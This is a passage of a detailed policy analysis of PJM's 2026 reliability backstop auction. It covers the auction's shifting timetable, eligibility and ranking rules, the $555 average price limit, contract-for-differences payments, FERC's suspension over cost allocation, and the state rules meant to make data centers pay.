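That was six months later than the signers had asked for. Policymakers objected, and in May PJM moved the auction up to September 2026, according to Aurora Energy Research's *The Road to Reliability* (2026). Paula Conboy, who chairs PJM's board, said that waiting until 2027 "presents a heightened reliability risk", as Acharya (2026) reported in *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*.

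| Version | Bidding period | Amount sought |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 proposal | March 2027 | About 15,000 MW, based on summer 2029 |
| June 30 proposal | September 10 to October 9, 2026 | The shortfall in the 2028/29 auction |
| July 31 filing with FERC | September 30 to October 21, 2026 | 6,831 MW |
| October 29 filing with FERC | March 1 to 28, 2027 | About 6,800 MW, to be recalculated |

Along with the earlier date, PJM planned a much smaller purchase. In April it had based the amount on the expected need in summer 2029, which Aurora Energy Research put at about 15,000 MW. From May on, the plan was to buy only enough to cover the shortfall in the auction for 2028/29. PJM also gave developers an extra year, until June 2032, to finish their plants.

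PJM filed the plan on July 31 and expected to announce the winners by December 2. On September 29, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly because of concerns about who would pay. PJM postponed the auction, and FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

PJM filed an amended plan on October 29. Under the new timetable, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM would set the final amount on April 28, 2027, and announce the results on May 10. FERC does not appear to have ruled on the plan by early December. It normally acts on such filings within 60 days, in this case by about December 28.

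The bidding is back to March 2027, the month PJM first proposed, but for less than half as much capacity. PJM had also wanted to choose the winners before the December 2026 capacity auction, so that any plant due to open by mid-2029 could take part in it. Such a plant will now have to sell its capacity for that year in one of the smaller follow-up auctions that PJM holds closer to the delivery year. The delay does not affect which capacity auctions later plants can join.

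### Matching data centers with developers

PJM is running a matchmaking service alongside the auction. It works with Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, to introduce companies that need capacity to developers who could build it. They asked interested companies to apply between June 9 and July 21, 2026, and expected to suggest the first matches in August. They planned to continue for about six to nine months, making new matches for companies whose first talks failed.

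PJM and the consultants keep the companies' information confidential and do not take part in the negotiations. They have not written a standard contract, because they expect more deals if companies can choose their own terms. A data center can contract with several power plants or share one with other data centers.

The industry strongly preferred private contracts. In April and May, PJM and Charles River Associates asked companies what terms they would accept. They received about 450 responses, and most of the responding buyers and sellers were ready to start matching immediately. In February comments published by PJM (2026), MAREC Action, a renewable energy group, had argued that private contracts would usually be more efficient than a central purchase because the parties could tailor them.

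The benefit of the matchmaking is less clear. Large technology companies can already find power plant developers, and PJM acknowledges that such contracts exist without its help. PJM also had an online board where companies could post capacity for sale, but few used it, partly because the posts were public. The new service may be most useful to smaller buyers, or to a developer whose plant is too large for any one customer.

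Private contracts would also reduce the amount PJM buys in the auction. To count, a contract must pair new capacity with a data center or other large load that will start operating by 2028/29. PJM would also subtract new capacity in a utility's state-approved plans, and large loads that have agreed to cut their use when power is short. Without these subtractions, customers could pay for two sets of plants to serve the same data center.

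A developer who fails to find a buyer can bid in the auction, but bids are binding, so the developer cannot withdraw one to accept a better private offer. Developers who lose the auction can return to the matchmaking.

### Which projects can compete

The signers left open which technologies could compete in the auction, and PJM decided to allow all of them, not only the "baseload" plants the administration wanted. New gas, nuclear, wind, solar and battery projects are eligible, as are upgrades that raise the output of existing plants and projects to rebuild closed ones. Companies that pay customers to cut their demand can also bid if they bring in new customers and have contracts with them for the full 15 years.

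*Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), the version of the auction plan that PJM's staff put to members on June 30, does not allow owners to win a contract by postponing an existing plant's retirement, renewing its license or switching it to another fuel. It also excludes plants that the federal government has ordered to stay open in an emergency.

The ban on fuel switching excludes projects like the coal-to-gas conversions that added roughly 2,000 MW to the July 2026 auction. Such conversions may be among the quickest ways to add capacity, but the signers had asked for new plants. If a conversion earns a plant more capacity credit, PJM allows it to reduce the amount PJM buys.

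PJM also excluded plants that had already sold capacity for 2028/29 or earlier, and plants whose owners had made a binding promise to offer it. PJM had already counted this capacity when it calculated the shortfall, so buying it in the backstop auction would appear to fill part of the gap without adding any power.

Every project must be ready to open by June 1, 2032. To show that this is realistic, developers of power plants and batteries have to provide:

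- a construction schedule and proof that they control the site
- plans for financing and permits
- evidence that they have bought major equipment or signed a memorandum to do so
- evidence that they or their contractor have built something similar before

A gas plant also needs evidence that a pipeline can supply it. These tests should remove the most speculative projects, but some of the tests are weak. A memorandum about a turbine may not guarantee a delivery date, and a plan to obtain permits does not guarantee approval.

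Developers must also post collateral equal to 20% of three years of payments at their offer price. A developer who offers 100 MW at $500 per MW-day must post about $11 million. PJM returns the collateral to losing bidders after the auction and holds the winners' collateral until at least a year after their plants open.

### How PJM would choose the winners

PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) contains the design that the board approved on July 27. PJM would rank projects by the year they can start supplying capacity, then by cost within each year. It would buy from the top of the list down until it had the amount it needed.

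PJM gave speed priority over price because the shortage begins in June 2028, and the later projects open after that, the longer it will last. A battery project that can open in 2029 and costs $620 per MW-day would therefore rank ahead of a gas plant that can open in 2031 and costs $450.

This ranking could work against the administration's preference for round-the-clock plants. In June, Aurora Energy Research estimated that four-hour batteries and efficient gas plants would both need about $500 per MW-day to break even. If their prices are similar, batteries have an advantage because they usually take less time to build. PJM gives batteries less credit per megawatt because they provide only a few hours of power at a time.

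A developer can ask for a different price each year, so PJM converts each offer into a single average that gives more weight to earlier years. PJM accepts or rejects each project as a whole. If the next project would push the total over the target, PJM can skip that project and choose one that fits, but it would rather buy slightly too little than too much.

PJM considers a plant's location in its ordinary auctions but not in the backstop auction. It does not forecast transmission limits 15 years ahead, so a plant in a zone with plenty of capacity counts as much as one beside a cluster of data centers. The auction could therefore meet its target without helping some of the places with the worst shortages.

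#### The $555 limit

PJM's plans for a price limit changed twice. In May it proposed calculating a limit from the bids themselves. By the end of June it preferred to reject any offer above $555 per MW-day, the top of the 2028/29 demand curve without the price collar. The board kept the $555 limit but applied it to the average cost of the winning projects, weighted by their size.

An individual project can therefore cost more than $555. PJM could accept 1,000 MW at $650 if it also accepted 1,000 MW at $460, since the average would be $555. This lets PJM accept a fast but expensive project while still limiting the total bill. The board did not explain in its July decision which projects PJM would drop if the earliest ones pushed the average above the limit.

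Winners receive the price they bid, so one expensive plant does not raise payments to the others. But PJM expects developers to bid close to what they think the highest winning bid will be, even if they need less.

PJM decided not to check the bids for market power. It argued that no single bidder could raise the price for everyone, and that a developer who disliked a cap on its offer could stay out of the auction. That is true, but a developer could still overcharge for its own plant. Competition would normally prevent this, but there may not be much. Aurora Energy Research warned that developers could bid strategically if they expected PJM to fall short of its target, since almost any eligible project would then win. In that case, the $555 limit would be customers' main protection.

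### What a winning plant would earn

Each contract covers only capacity, so the plant sells its electricity in the ordinary market and keeps the revenue. PJM considered covering electricity too, which would have given developers more certainty, but decided that such contracts would be more complicated and could weaken a plant's incentive to perform well.

The winner must also offer its capacity in the ordinary capacity auctions at a price of zero, so that it is almost certain to sell. If the auction price is below the contract price, the plant receives the difference, and if it is above, the plant pays the difference back. This arrangement is called a contract for differences.

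Take a plant with 100 MW of capacity and a contract price of $500 per MW-day. Whatever happens in the capacity auction, it earns about $18.3 million a year:

| Capacity auction price | Paid by the auction | Top-up or repayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28.92 (the price for 2024/25) | $1.1 million | $17.2 million top-up | $18.3 million |
| $325 (the price for 2028/29) | $11.9 million | $6.4 million top-up | $18.3 million |
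| $600 | $21.9 million | $3.7 million repayment | $18.3 million |

The repayment is part of PJM's design. In an example from its June proposal, a plant with a contract at $400 per MW-day pays back $100 when the auction price is $500. The board kept this settlement method in July.

New Jersey's failed 2011 program used similar contracts, but the state was in effect setting the wholesale price. PJM avoids this problem by proposing its contracts as part of a tariff that FERC regulates.

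#### Fewer than 15 years for most gas plants

All the contracts end in May 2043 regardless of when the plant opens, so only a project that is ready by June 2028 would receive the full 15 years. A plant that opens in June 2030 would get 13 years, and one that opens on the last permitted day would get 11.

Few new gas plants could open before about 2030, so most would get less than the 15 years of price certainty the signers requested. Their developers can ask for a higher price to make up for the shorter contract, but that makes it harder for PJM to stay within the $555 average.

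Developers also bear the risk that PJM will change how much credit it gives their type of plant, which makes their income less certain than the price. Suppose a developer builds a 200 MW eight-hour battery and sells 140 MW of capacity, using the 70% credit for 2027/28. If the credit later fell to 60%, PJM would pay for only 120 MW. At $500 per MW-day, the developer would lose about $3.7 million a year.

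#### The penalty for late plants

A plant that opens late must pay 20% of its contract price for each day of delay. For the 100 MW plant with a $500 contract, the penalty is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. The developer owes nothing if unfinished work on the transmission grid is the only cause of the delay. After three years of delay, PJM cancels the rest of the contract.

The penalty would discourage careless bids but might not stop a developer from abandoning a project. Three years of penalties come to about $11 million, the same as the collateral. At the construction costs Aurora Energy Research used in February, a gas plant that supplies 100 MW of capacity would cost roughly $270 million. If that cost rose by more than about 4%, abandoning the plant could be cheaper than finishing it, depending on how much the developer had already spent.

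### Would the auction produce $15 billion of plants?

The Energy Department wanted the agreement to lead to "more than $15 billion of reliable baseload power generation", according to the American Public Power Association, a group of publicly owned utilities. That amount could be the cost of building the plants or what customers would pay for them.

In February, Aurora Energy Research estimated how much $15 billion would buy, assuming efficient gas plants that cost about $2,300 per kilowatt to build. If the contracts had to cover nearly all the plants' costs, $15 billion would pay for about 6.5 GW, which PJM would count as roughly 5.5 GW of capacity. If the contracts covered only capacity and the owners kept the profits from selling electricity, the same money would support 10.6 GW.

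PJM chose contracts for capacity alone and set the target at 6,831 MW. Buying all of that from gas plants would take about 8,100 MW of them, because PJM discounts their output. On Aurora Energy Research's assumptions, the costs would be as follows:

| What the money covers | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Building the plants | $18.6 billion |
| Capacity payments needed, in present value | $11.4 billion |
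| Capacity payments at $555 for the full 15 years, not discounted | $20.8 billion |
| Part of those payments above a capacity price of $325 | $8.6 billion |

"More than $15 billion" is a reasonable construction cost for an auction that meets its July target entirely with gas plants. Utility Dive's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026) reported the Natural Resources Defense Council's estimate that PJM would pay "up to $20 billion." That estimate is also consistent with the target, since it matches the payments for 6,831 MW at the $555 limit over 15 years. It is a maximum because few plants would be open for all 15 years.

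The figure depends mostly on how much PJM buys. PJM will recalculate the target in April 2027. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought it could fall to as little as 630 MW. Gas plants for a target that small would cost about $1.7 billion to build. The Energy Department promised baseload plants, but the design doesn't guarantee that any of the plants will be baseload.

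If PJM bought 6,831 MW at $500 and the ordinary auctions kept clearing at $325, the top-ups would cost customers about $436 million a year, less than 3% of the $16.4 billion that PJM's July 2026 auction cost.

#### Are the prices high enough?

In June, Aurora Energy Research estimated that simple gas turbines would need more than $600 per MW-day to break even, because they run less often and earn little from selling electricity. At that price they could win only if cheaper projects brought the average down. Efficient gas plants and batteries would break even at about $500, only 11% below the limit. The firm considered its estimates a minimum, since developers would probably add something for the risk of higher connection costs or lower capacity credits.

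These prices are much higher than the $289 per MW-day that PJM had estimated a new gas turbine would need from the capacity market. If PJM's estimate were right, developers could build turbines profitably under the price collar and the region would hardly need a special auction. The March bids should give a better idea of who is right, although developers may ask for more than their costs.

The same study also supports long contracts, since a developer with a guaranteed price can borrow more cheaply. Aurora Energy Research assumed that investors would accept an 8% return on income from a 15-year contract but would want 11% on income from yearly auctions. The higher return would raise the break-even price from about $500 to about $600 per MW-day. A long contract could therefore get the same plant built for about $100 less, as long as customers accept the risk that investors would otherwise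 bear.

### Can the plants be built in time?

The auction is supposed to make up for a shortage that starts in June 2028, but PJM will not choose the winners until May 2027 and will let their plants open as late as June 2032. Many of the plants will therefore open too late for the year PJM used to set the target.

Getting gas turbines is the hardest problem. PJM has estimated the wait at three to four years, while Aurora Energy Research cited reports of five to seven. A developer who ordered a turbine after winning in May 2027 would receive it between mid-2030 and mid-2031 by PJM's estimate, and would still have to install it. By the longer estimate, it would arrive between mid-2032 and mid-2034, after the deadline for opening the plant. Only developers who already have a place in a manufacturer's queue can be confident of finishing on time.

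For this reason, it makes sense for PJM to require evidence about equipment, but a developer who has already reserved a turbine, found a site and arranged financing may have intended to build the plant anyway. In that case, the contract would raise the price customers pay without adding a plant. PJM reduced this risk by excluding projects that had already committed capacity to earlier auctions, but it cannot know what the remaining developers would have done without a contract.

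#### The record of an earlier fast track

PJM tried to speed up new plants in 2025 with the Reliability Resource Initiative, a program for projects that were nearly ready to build. Aurora Energy Research found that the program had selected only about 4 GW of capacity due to open before 2029. By February 2026, developers had withdrawn 2.5 GW of projects, probably because of high costs or trouble with construction. The firm doubted that an auction in September 2026 could attract much more new capacity than this program had.

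CPV Oregon, a proposed 1,475 MW gas plant in Ohio, was one of the projects that withdrew. Its developer learned that connecting it to the grid would cost $878 per kilowatt, or about $1.3 billion. The same company's CPV Shay project in West Virginia received an estimate of only $86 per kilowatt, and few developers could have predicted such a large difference.

Winners of the backstop auction face the same risk. They will not get a faster route through PJM's connection studies, and they must pay for any grid upgrades their plants require. Many will have to bid before those studies are finished. PJM began studying one group of applications in April 2026 and plans to finish in April 2028, so a developer in that group could win a contract almost a year before learning the final cost of its connection. If that cost were similar to CPV Oregon's, the developer would probably prefer to pay the penalty.

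The backstop auction's 6.8 GW target is also large by PJM's recent standards. The four capacity auctions for 2024/25 through 2027/28 together attracted about 4.9 GW from new plants and upgrades.

#### The case for going ahead anyway

PJM expects the shortage to last beyond 2029. In June it projected that the region could be 50 to 60 GW short within ten years, mainly because of large new loads. If that forecast is roughly right, a gas plant that opens in 2031 will still be useful, although it will be too late to help in 2028. Utilities have lowered their forecasts since then, which weakens the case for such plants but also reduces the amount of new capacity PJM needs.

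Some of the eligible projects can also be ready much sooner than a new gas plant. Batteries do not need turbines, upgrades use existing sites, and customers can agree to cut their demand without building a power plant. PJM gives all of these an advantage by ranking projects by date. It is uncertain how much they could supply, but they keep the auction from depending entirely on turbine manufacturers.

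MAREC Action wanted PJM to focus first on projects that had signed connection agreements but could not open because the grid upgrades they needed were unfinished. These projects might produce power sooner than anything PJM could buy in the auction. PJM could do this and still hold the auction, and some of these projects might be able to bid, but a long contract does not remove a delay caused by unfinished transmission lines.

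Aurora Energy Research's broader objection was that the auction would be too small. In February it calculated that PJM could need 24 GW of new capacity by 2030 and that $15 billion of contracts would cover at most 10 GW of it. The July target was lower still, so there is good reason not to expect the auction to end the shortage. But a smaller purchase also limits the damage if the demand forecasts are wrong.

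### The danger of a permanent second market

PJM describes the auction as a one-time measure before it returns to the ordinary market, but developers may not believe this. If long contracts are more attractive than yearly prices, a developer that loses in March could keep its plant out of the ordinary auction and wait for a second backstop auction. The shortage would then continue, giving PJM a reason to hold one.

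Aurora Energy Research thought the auction could create two separate markets, with long contracts for new plants and yearly prices for existing ones. Customers might pay for new plants when keeping existing ones open would have been cheaper. New England's grid operator once guaranteed new plants their price for several years, but FERC eventually ordered it to stop because the guarantee was bad for competition.

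New plants with contracts can also displace plants without them. The firm modeled the effect of PJM buying about 6 GW of capacity from new gas plants that open between 2032 and 2034. In the model, this lowered capacity prices in the mid-2030s, and investors built about 3 GW less elsewhere, so total capacity rose by only about 3 GW.

PJM required the winners of the backstop auction to sell their capacity in the ordinary auctions. It had considered removing them and the demand they served from those auctions, but worried that this would begin to split the market. PJM also promised to hold only one backstop auction, but that promise is less convincing, because a paper it published in May listed regular long-term contracts among possible reforms to the capacity market.

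Customers would also be committed to these prices until 2043. If data center growth slowed and capacity prices fell back to $28.92, the top-ups on 6,831 MW of $500 contracts would rise to almost $1.2 billion a year. But customers would be paying very little for the rest of their capacity, which would make the top-ups easier to afford. When capacity is expensive, the top-ups shrink and can turn into repayments. The contracts therefore work somewhat like insurance, and they are a bad deal mainly if the region does not end up needing the plants.

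The contracts would also make it more expensive for a state to leave PJM. Under the October filing, a load-serving entity that left would still owe its share of the charges until the contracts ended, PJM Inside Lines reported. If FERC approves this and Shapiro later follows through on his threat to withdraw Pennsylvania, the state's suppliers could be paying for PJM's new power plants until 2043.

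## Making data centers pay for the new plants

The Statement of Principles called for data centers to pay for the plants that PJM buys in the backstop auction. But PJM can charge only the utilities and retail suppliers that serve data centers, so the Statement relied on the states to pass the charge on. By early December 2026, neither step was finished. FERC had suspended the auction, mainly because of how PJM planned to divide the cost, and the data center rates that Ohio and Virginia had approved in 2025 were designed for other costs.

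### Two steps under two regulators

In the first step, PJM would bill load-serving entities, starting with those serving new data centers that have neither their own capacity nor an agreement to cut their use when power is short. Any remaining cost would go to suppliers still short of capacity, according to Akin.

In the second step, state utility commissions would design retail rates that recover the charge from those data centers. Suppose a utility serves a city and one new 200 MW data center that has no supply of its own. PJM could bill the utility for 200 MW of backstop capacity, but without a state rule, the utility might recover the money from all its customers.

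Neither PJM nor FERC can complete the second step, because data centers are retail customers and the states oversee retail rates. Partly for the same reason, FERC rejected PJM's plan for cutting power to data centers on October 9, 2026, Howland reported.

The division between wholesale and retail sales also limits the states. A state commission cannot change what PJM charges a utility, just as New Jersey could not set its own wholesale price in 2011.

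When PJM filed the auction plan in July, it said the plan "relies on each of the PJM states" to decide which retail customers should pay, according to Utility Dive. PJM also left each state to define a "large load" for this purpose.

States would have to do this in different ways. Virginia's main utilities own power plants and sell electricity at regulated rates, so the state commission can put data centers in a separate rate class. In Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, large customers can choose their own supplier, whose prices the commission does not set. But the commission does regulate the local distribution utility, which records how much capacity each customer is responsible for. A state could tell the utility to assign the backstop megawatts to data centers, and PJM would then bill their suppliers.

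### The governors' promise and PJM's warning

In the Statement of Principles, the governors promised to make sure that their utility commissions "design rate class structures" that charge the cost of the new plants to "new data center loads" that have neither their own capacity nor an agreement to cut their electricity use. The heading above this promise includes the words "Protect Residential Customers".

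A governor can't order a commission to adopt a rate. Governors appoint the commissioners in most PJM states, and they can propose laws or argue for a rate before the commission, but the commissioners must make their own decision based on the evidence. In Virginia the legislature elects the commissioners, so the governor has even less influence. Rate cases often take many months, and the signers wanted the auction to start only eight months after they made the promise.

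PJM's president thought the states were moving too slowly. In a May 5 letter to the governors, Mills (2026) warned that if states lacked suitable rules when PJM held the auction, it would be "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". Existing state rules might then pass the costs to "other consumers". He added that the uncertainty could lead to protests at FERC or discourage companies from taking part.

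Mills sent copies of the letter to all five FERC commissioners, two officials at the National Energy Dominance Council, Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly, and Dennis Deters, an Ohio commissioner who led the organization of PJM's state regulators. The people who had asked for the auction and those who would have to approve it could therefore see what work the governors had yet to finish.

He was right that cost allocation could delay the auction. But he put the responsibility on the states, whereas FERC later told PJM to look again at its own rules.

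### What three states did

Ohio and Virginia had approved special rates for data centers before the governors made their promise. These rates address a similar problem, the risk that a utility builds for a data center that opens late, uses less power than expected or never opens.

**Ohio.** In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a rate for new data centers of more than 25 MW in the territory of the distribution utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, including four years to build up to full use, these data centers must pay for at least 85% of the demand they sign up for, even if they use less. A data center that signs up for 200 MW and uses only 50 MW still pays for 170 MW. A company that cancels its project owes an exit fee.

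DeWine referred to Ohio's special rates in his February 2026 letter to PJM. The rates follow the principle he had endorsed, but they cover the equipment that delivers power. AEP Ohio's customers buy generation separately, so the minimum payment does not by itself make them pay for PJM's new plants.

In November 2025, Virginia's State Corporation Commission created a rate class for Dominion Energy customers with steady, high demand of 25 MW or more, mainly data centers. The rates start in January 2027. Customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for transmission and distribution on at least 85% of their contracted demand, and for generation on at least 60%. A data center that contracts for 100 MW and uses 40 MW would pay for 85 MW of transmission and distribution and 60 MW of generation.

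Because this rate class includes generation, it is an obvious place for Virginia to put the backstop charge. The commission would still need to decide that these customers should pay all of it, including any part that PJM bills to Dominion for data centers that have not opened.

**New Jersey.** A state senate bill, S.731, would require large data centers to pay all the costs attributable to them, including those from the backstop auction. Base Power's *Base urges PJM to contour its backstop procurement proposal* describes the bill as the state's response to PJM's call for action.

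A data center could avoid the charge by contracting for its own capacity. It could also pay for programs that reduce other customers' demand, either through a private contract or through its local utility. Base Power, which installs batteries in homes, could earn money from such programs, so it has a commercial interest in the bill.

The second exemption is more generous than the governors' formula. They promised to spare data centers that agreed to cut their own use, but under the bill a data center could keep running during a shortage if it had paid other customers to use less. This could help the grid just as much if those customers cut their demand when PJM needs it.

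Each state would also need to know which customers to charge. FERC helped with this on October 9 by approving PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. The registry could make large data centers harder to overlook, but it does not determine who pays.

### How PJM first planned to divide the cost

PJM's plan changed several times before it reached FERC. In April, PJM (2026) proposed charging electricity distributors, each according to its share of the capacity PJM wanted to buy. The distributors would work with suppliers, data centers and state commissions to decide how much capacity their area needed.

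In the plan that the board approved in July, PJM would charge load-serving entities instead:

1. PJM would divide the purchase among its zones according to how much it expected large loads in each to grow between summer 2026 and summer 2028. A zone with 15% of the growth would be responsible for 15% of the purchase.
2. The distribution utility in each zone would assign the zone's megawatts to customers, following any rules set by the state.
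3. PJM would bill each supplier for the megawatts assigned to its customers.

If the utility did not assign the megawatts, PJM would charge every supplier in the zone based on its customers' share of peak demand. Homes, shops and factories would help pay for plants PJM was buying because of data centers. PJM called this a "backstop", but it would apply wherever a state and its utility had done nothing.

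PJM wanted the zones' shares to stay fixed for the full 15 years. Developers would know that someone was responsible for paying them, but a zone would keep its share even if its data centers never opened.

Some areas would not pay. PJM excluded utilities that supply their own capacity outside the ordinary auction, and left their needs out of the amount it planned to buy. An area could also opt out if the state did not regulate its rates, as with some municipal and cooperative utilities, and it could show that it had no way to charge data centers for the capacity. It needed written support from the governor, the body that set its rates and the data center. Areas that were meeting their needs through peak-demand reduction programs provided for in state law could opt out too.

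#### What consumer advocates objected to

Consumer advocates wanted PJM to follow the Statement of Principles more closely. In February, Delaware's public advocate told PJM that the auction should align with the statement, and gave a separate presentation with the advocates from Maryland and Pennsylvania.

The Joint Consumer Advocates were mainly concerned about suppliers with no data centers to charge. If PJM divided the cost by zone, such a supplier could still receive a bill, perhaps because the data centers in the forecast never arrived. PJM expected the states to resolve this, but the advocates wrote that it was "unclear what a state can do" when the supplier has no data center customer. They argued that dividing the cost this way would disregard the "explicit language" of the Statement of Principles.

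The signers had a good point when they asked PJM to charge suppliers that serve data centers first. PJM's July plan improved on a simple division by zone, because utilities could assign the megawatts to particular customers, but it still left the states to do most of the work of making data centers pay. If none of the expected data centers opened, even a state with the right rules would have no customers to apply them to.

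The signers' own formula didn't solve this problem either. It divided any remaining cost among suppliers that were short of capacity, and those suppliers could also pass it on to households.

### One zone's bill

This example shows how much a state rule could matter. Suppose a zone has a peak demand of 10,000 MW, including 1,000 MW from new data centers without their own supply, and PJM makes the zone responsible for 1,000 MW of new capacity. The new plants' contracts average $500 per MW-day, and the ordinary capacity auction clears at $325 per MW-day.

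Customers already pay the $325 through the ordinary auction, so the backstop charge is the difference of $175. For 1,000 MW over a year, that comes to $63.9 million.

| Who pays each year | No state rule | State charges the new data centers |
|---|---|---|
| New data centers, 1,000 MW in total | $6.4 million | $63.9 million |
| All other customers, 9,000 MW in total | $57.5 million | Nothing |
| One 100 MW data center | $640,000 | $6.4 million |
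| One home responsible for 3 kW | $19 | Nothing |

Without a state rule, the data centers pay only 10% of the cost of the new plants, because they make up 10% of demand. With a state rule, a 100 MW data center pays ten times as much for the plants, which adds about half to the $11.9 million it already pays for capacity at the auction price.

For the home, the difference is about $1.60 a month, compared with roughly $30 a month for ordinary capacity at $325. On the same assumptions, the backstop charge for the whole region would be about $436 million a year. The market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's cost to data centers, so even keeping the governors' promise in every state would cover only a small part of what data centers add to other customers' bills.

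The charge would also start small, because plants receive payments only for capacity they deliver and many will open after 2028. It would be smaller still if PJM bought less capacity. If PJM bought 630 MW, the low figure from the investment bank Jefferies, and this zone kept the same share, the home would pay about $1.80 a year without a state rule.

The charge rises when ordinary capacity becomes cheaper. At $28.92, the price for 2024/25, the zone would owe $171.9 million a year. The home's share would be about $52 without a state rule, but its ordinary capacity bill would fall by far more.

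Canceled projects are harder to deal with. Suppose only half the expected data centers open, but the zone's share stays at 1,000 MW. If the state charges all $63.9 million to those that open, each 100 MW data center pays $12.8 million instead of $6.4 million. Their owners could reasonably object to paying for competitors' canceled projects. If none open, the other customers pay everything, and the home's charge rises to about $21 a year.

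A state could protect against this by requiring companies to sign contracts and post collateral before a utility includes them in its forecast. Ohio and Virginia already use minimum payments to protect customers from paying for unused grid equipment or generation. Minimum payments could work here too, but only if the company signs before PJM decides how much to buy.

### Why FERC suspended the auction

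PJM left almost no room for delay. As of August 28, PJM (2026) expected FERC's order on September 29 and planned to open bidding the next day. Its schedule also included workshops on the rules in August and a training session for bidders on September 14, before it knew whether FERC would approve the plan.

FERC did accept the plan on September 29, but it suspended it for five months, the longest suspension that the Federal Power Act allows. It also ordered a paper hearing, in which the parties argue in writing, on three subjects:

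- how PJM would divide the cost
- what a transmission owner would owe if it left PJM
- how much collateral load-serving entities would have to post

These subjects all concern the buyers' side. FERC did not order a hearing on the 15-year contracts, the $555 average price limit or the choice of winning plants.

FERC also opened a case under Section 206 so it could order changes after the hearing. But it encouraged PJM to skip the hearing by filing a better proposal under Section 205, as Troutman Energy Report explained. This was probably quicker.

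FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess". Howland linked her criticism to PJM's delay of the auction and reported that FERC had focused on cost allocation. Swett had been much more optimistic in January, when she saw many shared principles in the signers' plan and the PJM board's plan and said that FERC was "ready to quickly evaluate any proposals", Utility Dive reported. Eight months later, developers who had prepared bids learned of the delay the day before the bidding window was due to open.

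One argument for going ahead was that the shortage was due to start in June 2028, and a five-month delay could make it harder to get plants built. PJM could also have corrected the division of costs later, since few plants would receive payments before 2028.

But the auction would have committed buyers to payments until 2043 before they knew their shares. FERC generally requires wholesale charges to fall, at least roughly, on the customers who cause a cost or benefit from it. A fixed share based on two forecasts could easily put costs on the wrong customers. A supplier also could not judge what the auction would cost without knowing how much collateral it would have to post.

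#### The collateral problem

If a supplier went bankrupt or refused to pay, the other suppliers that owed backstop charges would have to cover the missing money. PJM therefore planned to require collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, due within 90 days of the delivery year.

The collateral was large compared with the likely charges. In the example above, suppliers would post $1.5 billion to guarantee annual payments of $63.9 million, enough to cover more than 23 years of charges, although the longest contracts last 15. Even if the ordinary capacity price fell to $28.92, the collateral would cover almost nine years.

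Collateral costs money even when nobody defaults. If a bank charged 1% a year for a guarantee, the suppliers in the example would pay it $15 million a year, almost a quarter of the backstop charge. A small municipal utility responsible for 50 MW because of one data center would have to post $75 million in collateral.

The rule also put states that acted at a disadvantage in one respect. The collateral requirement of $1.5 million per megawatt applied where a utility had assigned the charge to particular customers. If the utility had assigned nothing and PJM spread the cost over everyone, PJM would demand collateral only from a supplier that it considered an unreasonable credit risk. This has some logic, because thousands of households are less likely to stop paying at once than a single data center company. But protecting households would make the auction more expensive for the suppliers that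 served data centers.

### The October changes

The Energy Department intervened soon after the suspension with a filing at FERC, which *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes as rare. The department wanted large users to pay for new plants and asked for better information about them. It suggested continuously tracking whether each project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", so that PJM could charge the customers responsible for the investment.

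This would address one of the main weaknesses in the July plan, the 15-year shares based on a forecast. But the Department of Energy pressed PJM, not the states, to act. Its *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) noted that the governors of all 13 states had joined the January statement, but did not mention their promise to work on retail rates.

PJM chose the quicker option that FERC had suggested. It discussed its changes with members on October 22 and filed them a week later. PJM Inside Lines describes changes to all three parts of the plan that FERC had questioned, and to the exemptions:

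| Issue | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each zone's share | Forecast growth in large loads from 2026 to 2028 | Growth from the actual 2026 summer peak to the 2028/29 forecast, using firm additions |
| Collateral from suppliers | $1.5 million per megawatt | A lower uniform rate and revised payment terms |
| Leaving PJM | Transmission owner pays remaining obligations in advance | Supplier stays responsible until the contracts end |
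| Municipal and cooperative utilities | Some may opt out | No opt-out |
| Areas with programs to reduce peak demand | May opt out if state law provides for the program | May opt out with a plan that lasts at least five years |

The new division of costs starts with demand that PJM has measured. Distribution utilities must then report their firm growth in large loads before bidding opens, and each zone's share of the costs depends on how much it contributes to the region's growth.

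Suppose a utility had expected 1,000 MW of large loads in 2026 and 3,000 MW in 2028. Under the July plan, its growth would be 2,000 MW. Now suppose only 600 MW had arrived by summer 2026 and the utility could identify 1,500 MW of firm demand for 2028. Under the October plan, its growth would be 900 MW. Projects that existed only in an optimistic forecast would no longer raise its customers' share of the cost.

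This makes the division fairer, but a utility could now reduce its zone's share by underreporting growth. And the later figure is still a forecast. A company could sign a contract, be counted in the utility's report and then cancel its data center after PJM had bought the capacity.

The new exit rule is also less severe. Under the July plan, a transmission owner with an obligation of 1,000 MW and ten years left would have had to pay about $1.8 billion up front to leave, if PJM calculated the debt at a full contract price of $500. PJM planned to use this money to reduce the costs of the large loads that remained. Under the October plan, the supplier would still owe its charges after leaving, but it would not have to pay the $1.8 billion up front.

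The consulting firm ICF concluded that the revised plan reduced risks for utilities, Howland reported. The plan lowers collateral and ends the advance payment, which is consistent with that conclusion. Small public and cooperative utilities may be less pleased, because they lose their opt-out. In February, Blue Ridge Power Agency, which represents several of them in Virginia, supported bringing new supply online quickly while protecting customers from higher capacity prices.

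PJM can measure growth more accurately and bill the right zone, but the states still have to make sure that their data centers pay the charge.

### What technology companies promised

Technology companies did not sign the Statement of Principles, but seven of them made a separate promise to the White House on March 4, 2026. In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Oracle committed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers. They also agreed to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require, according to the White House.

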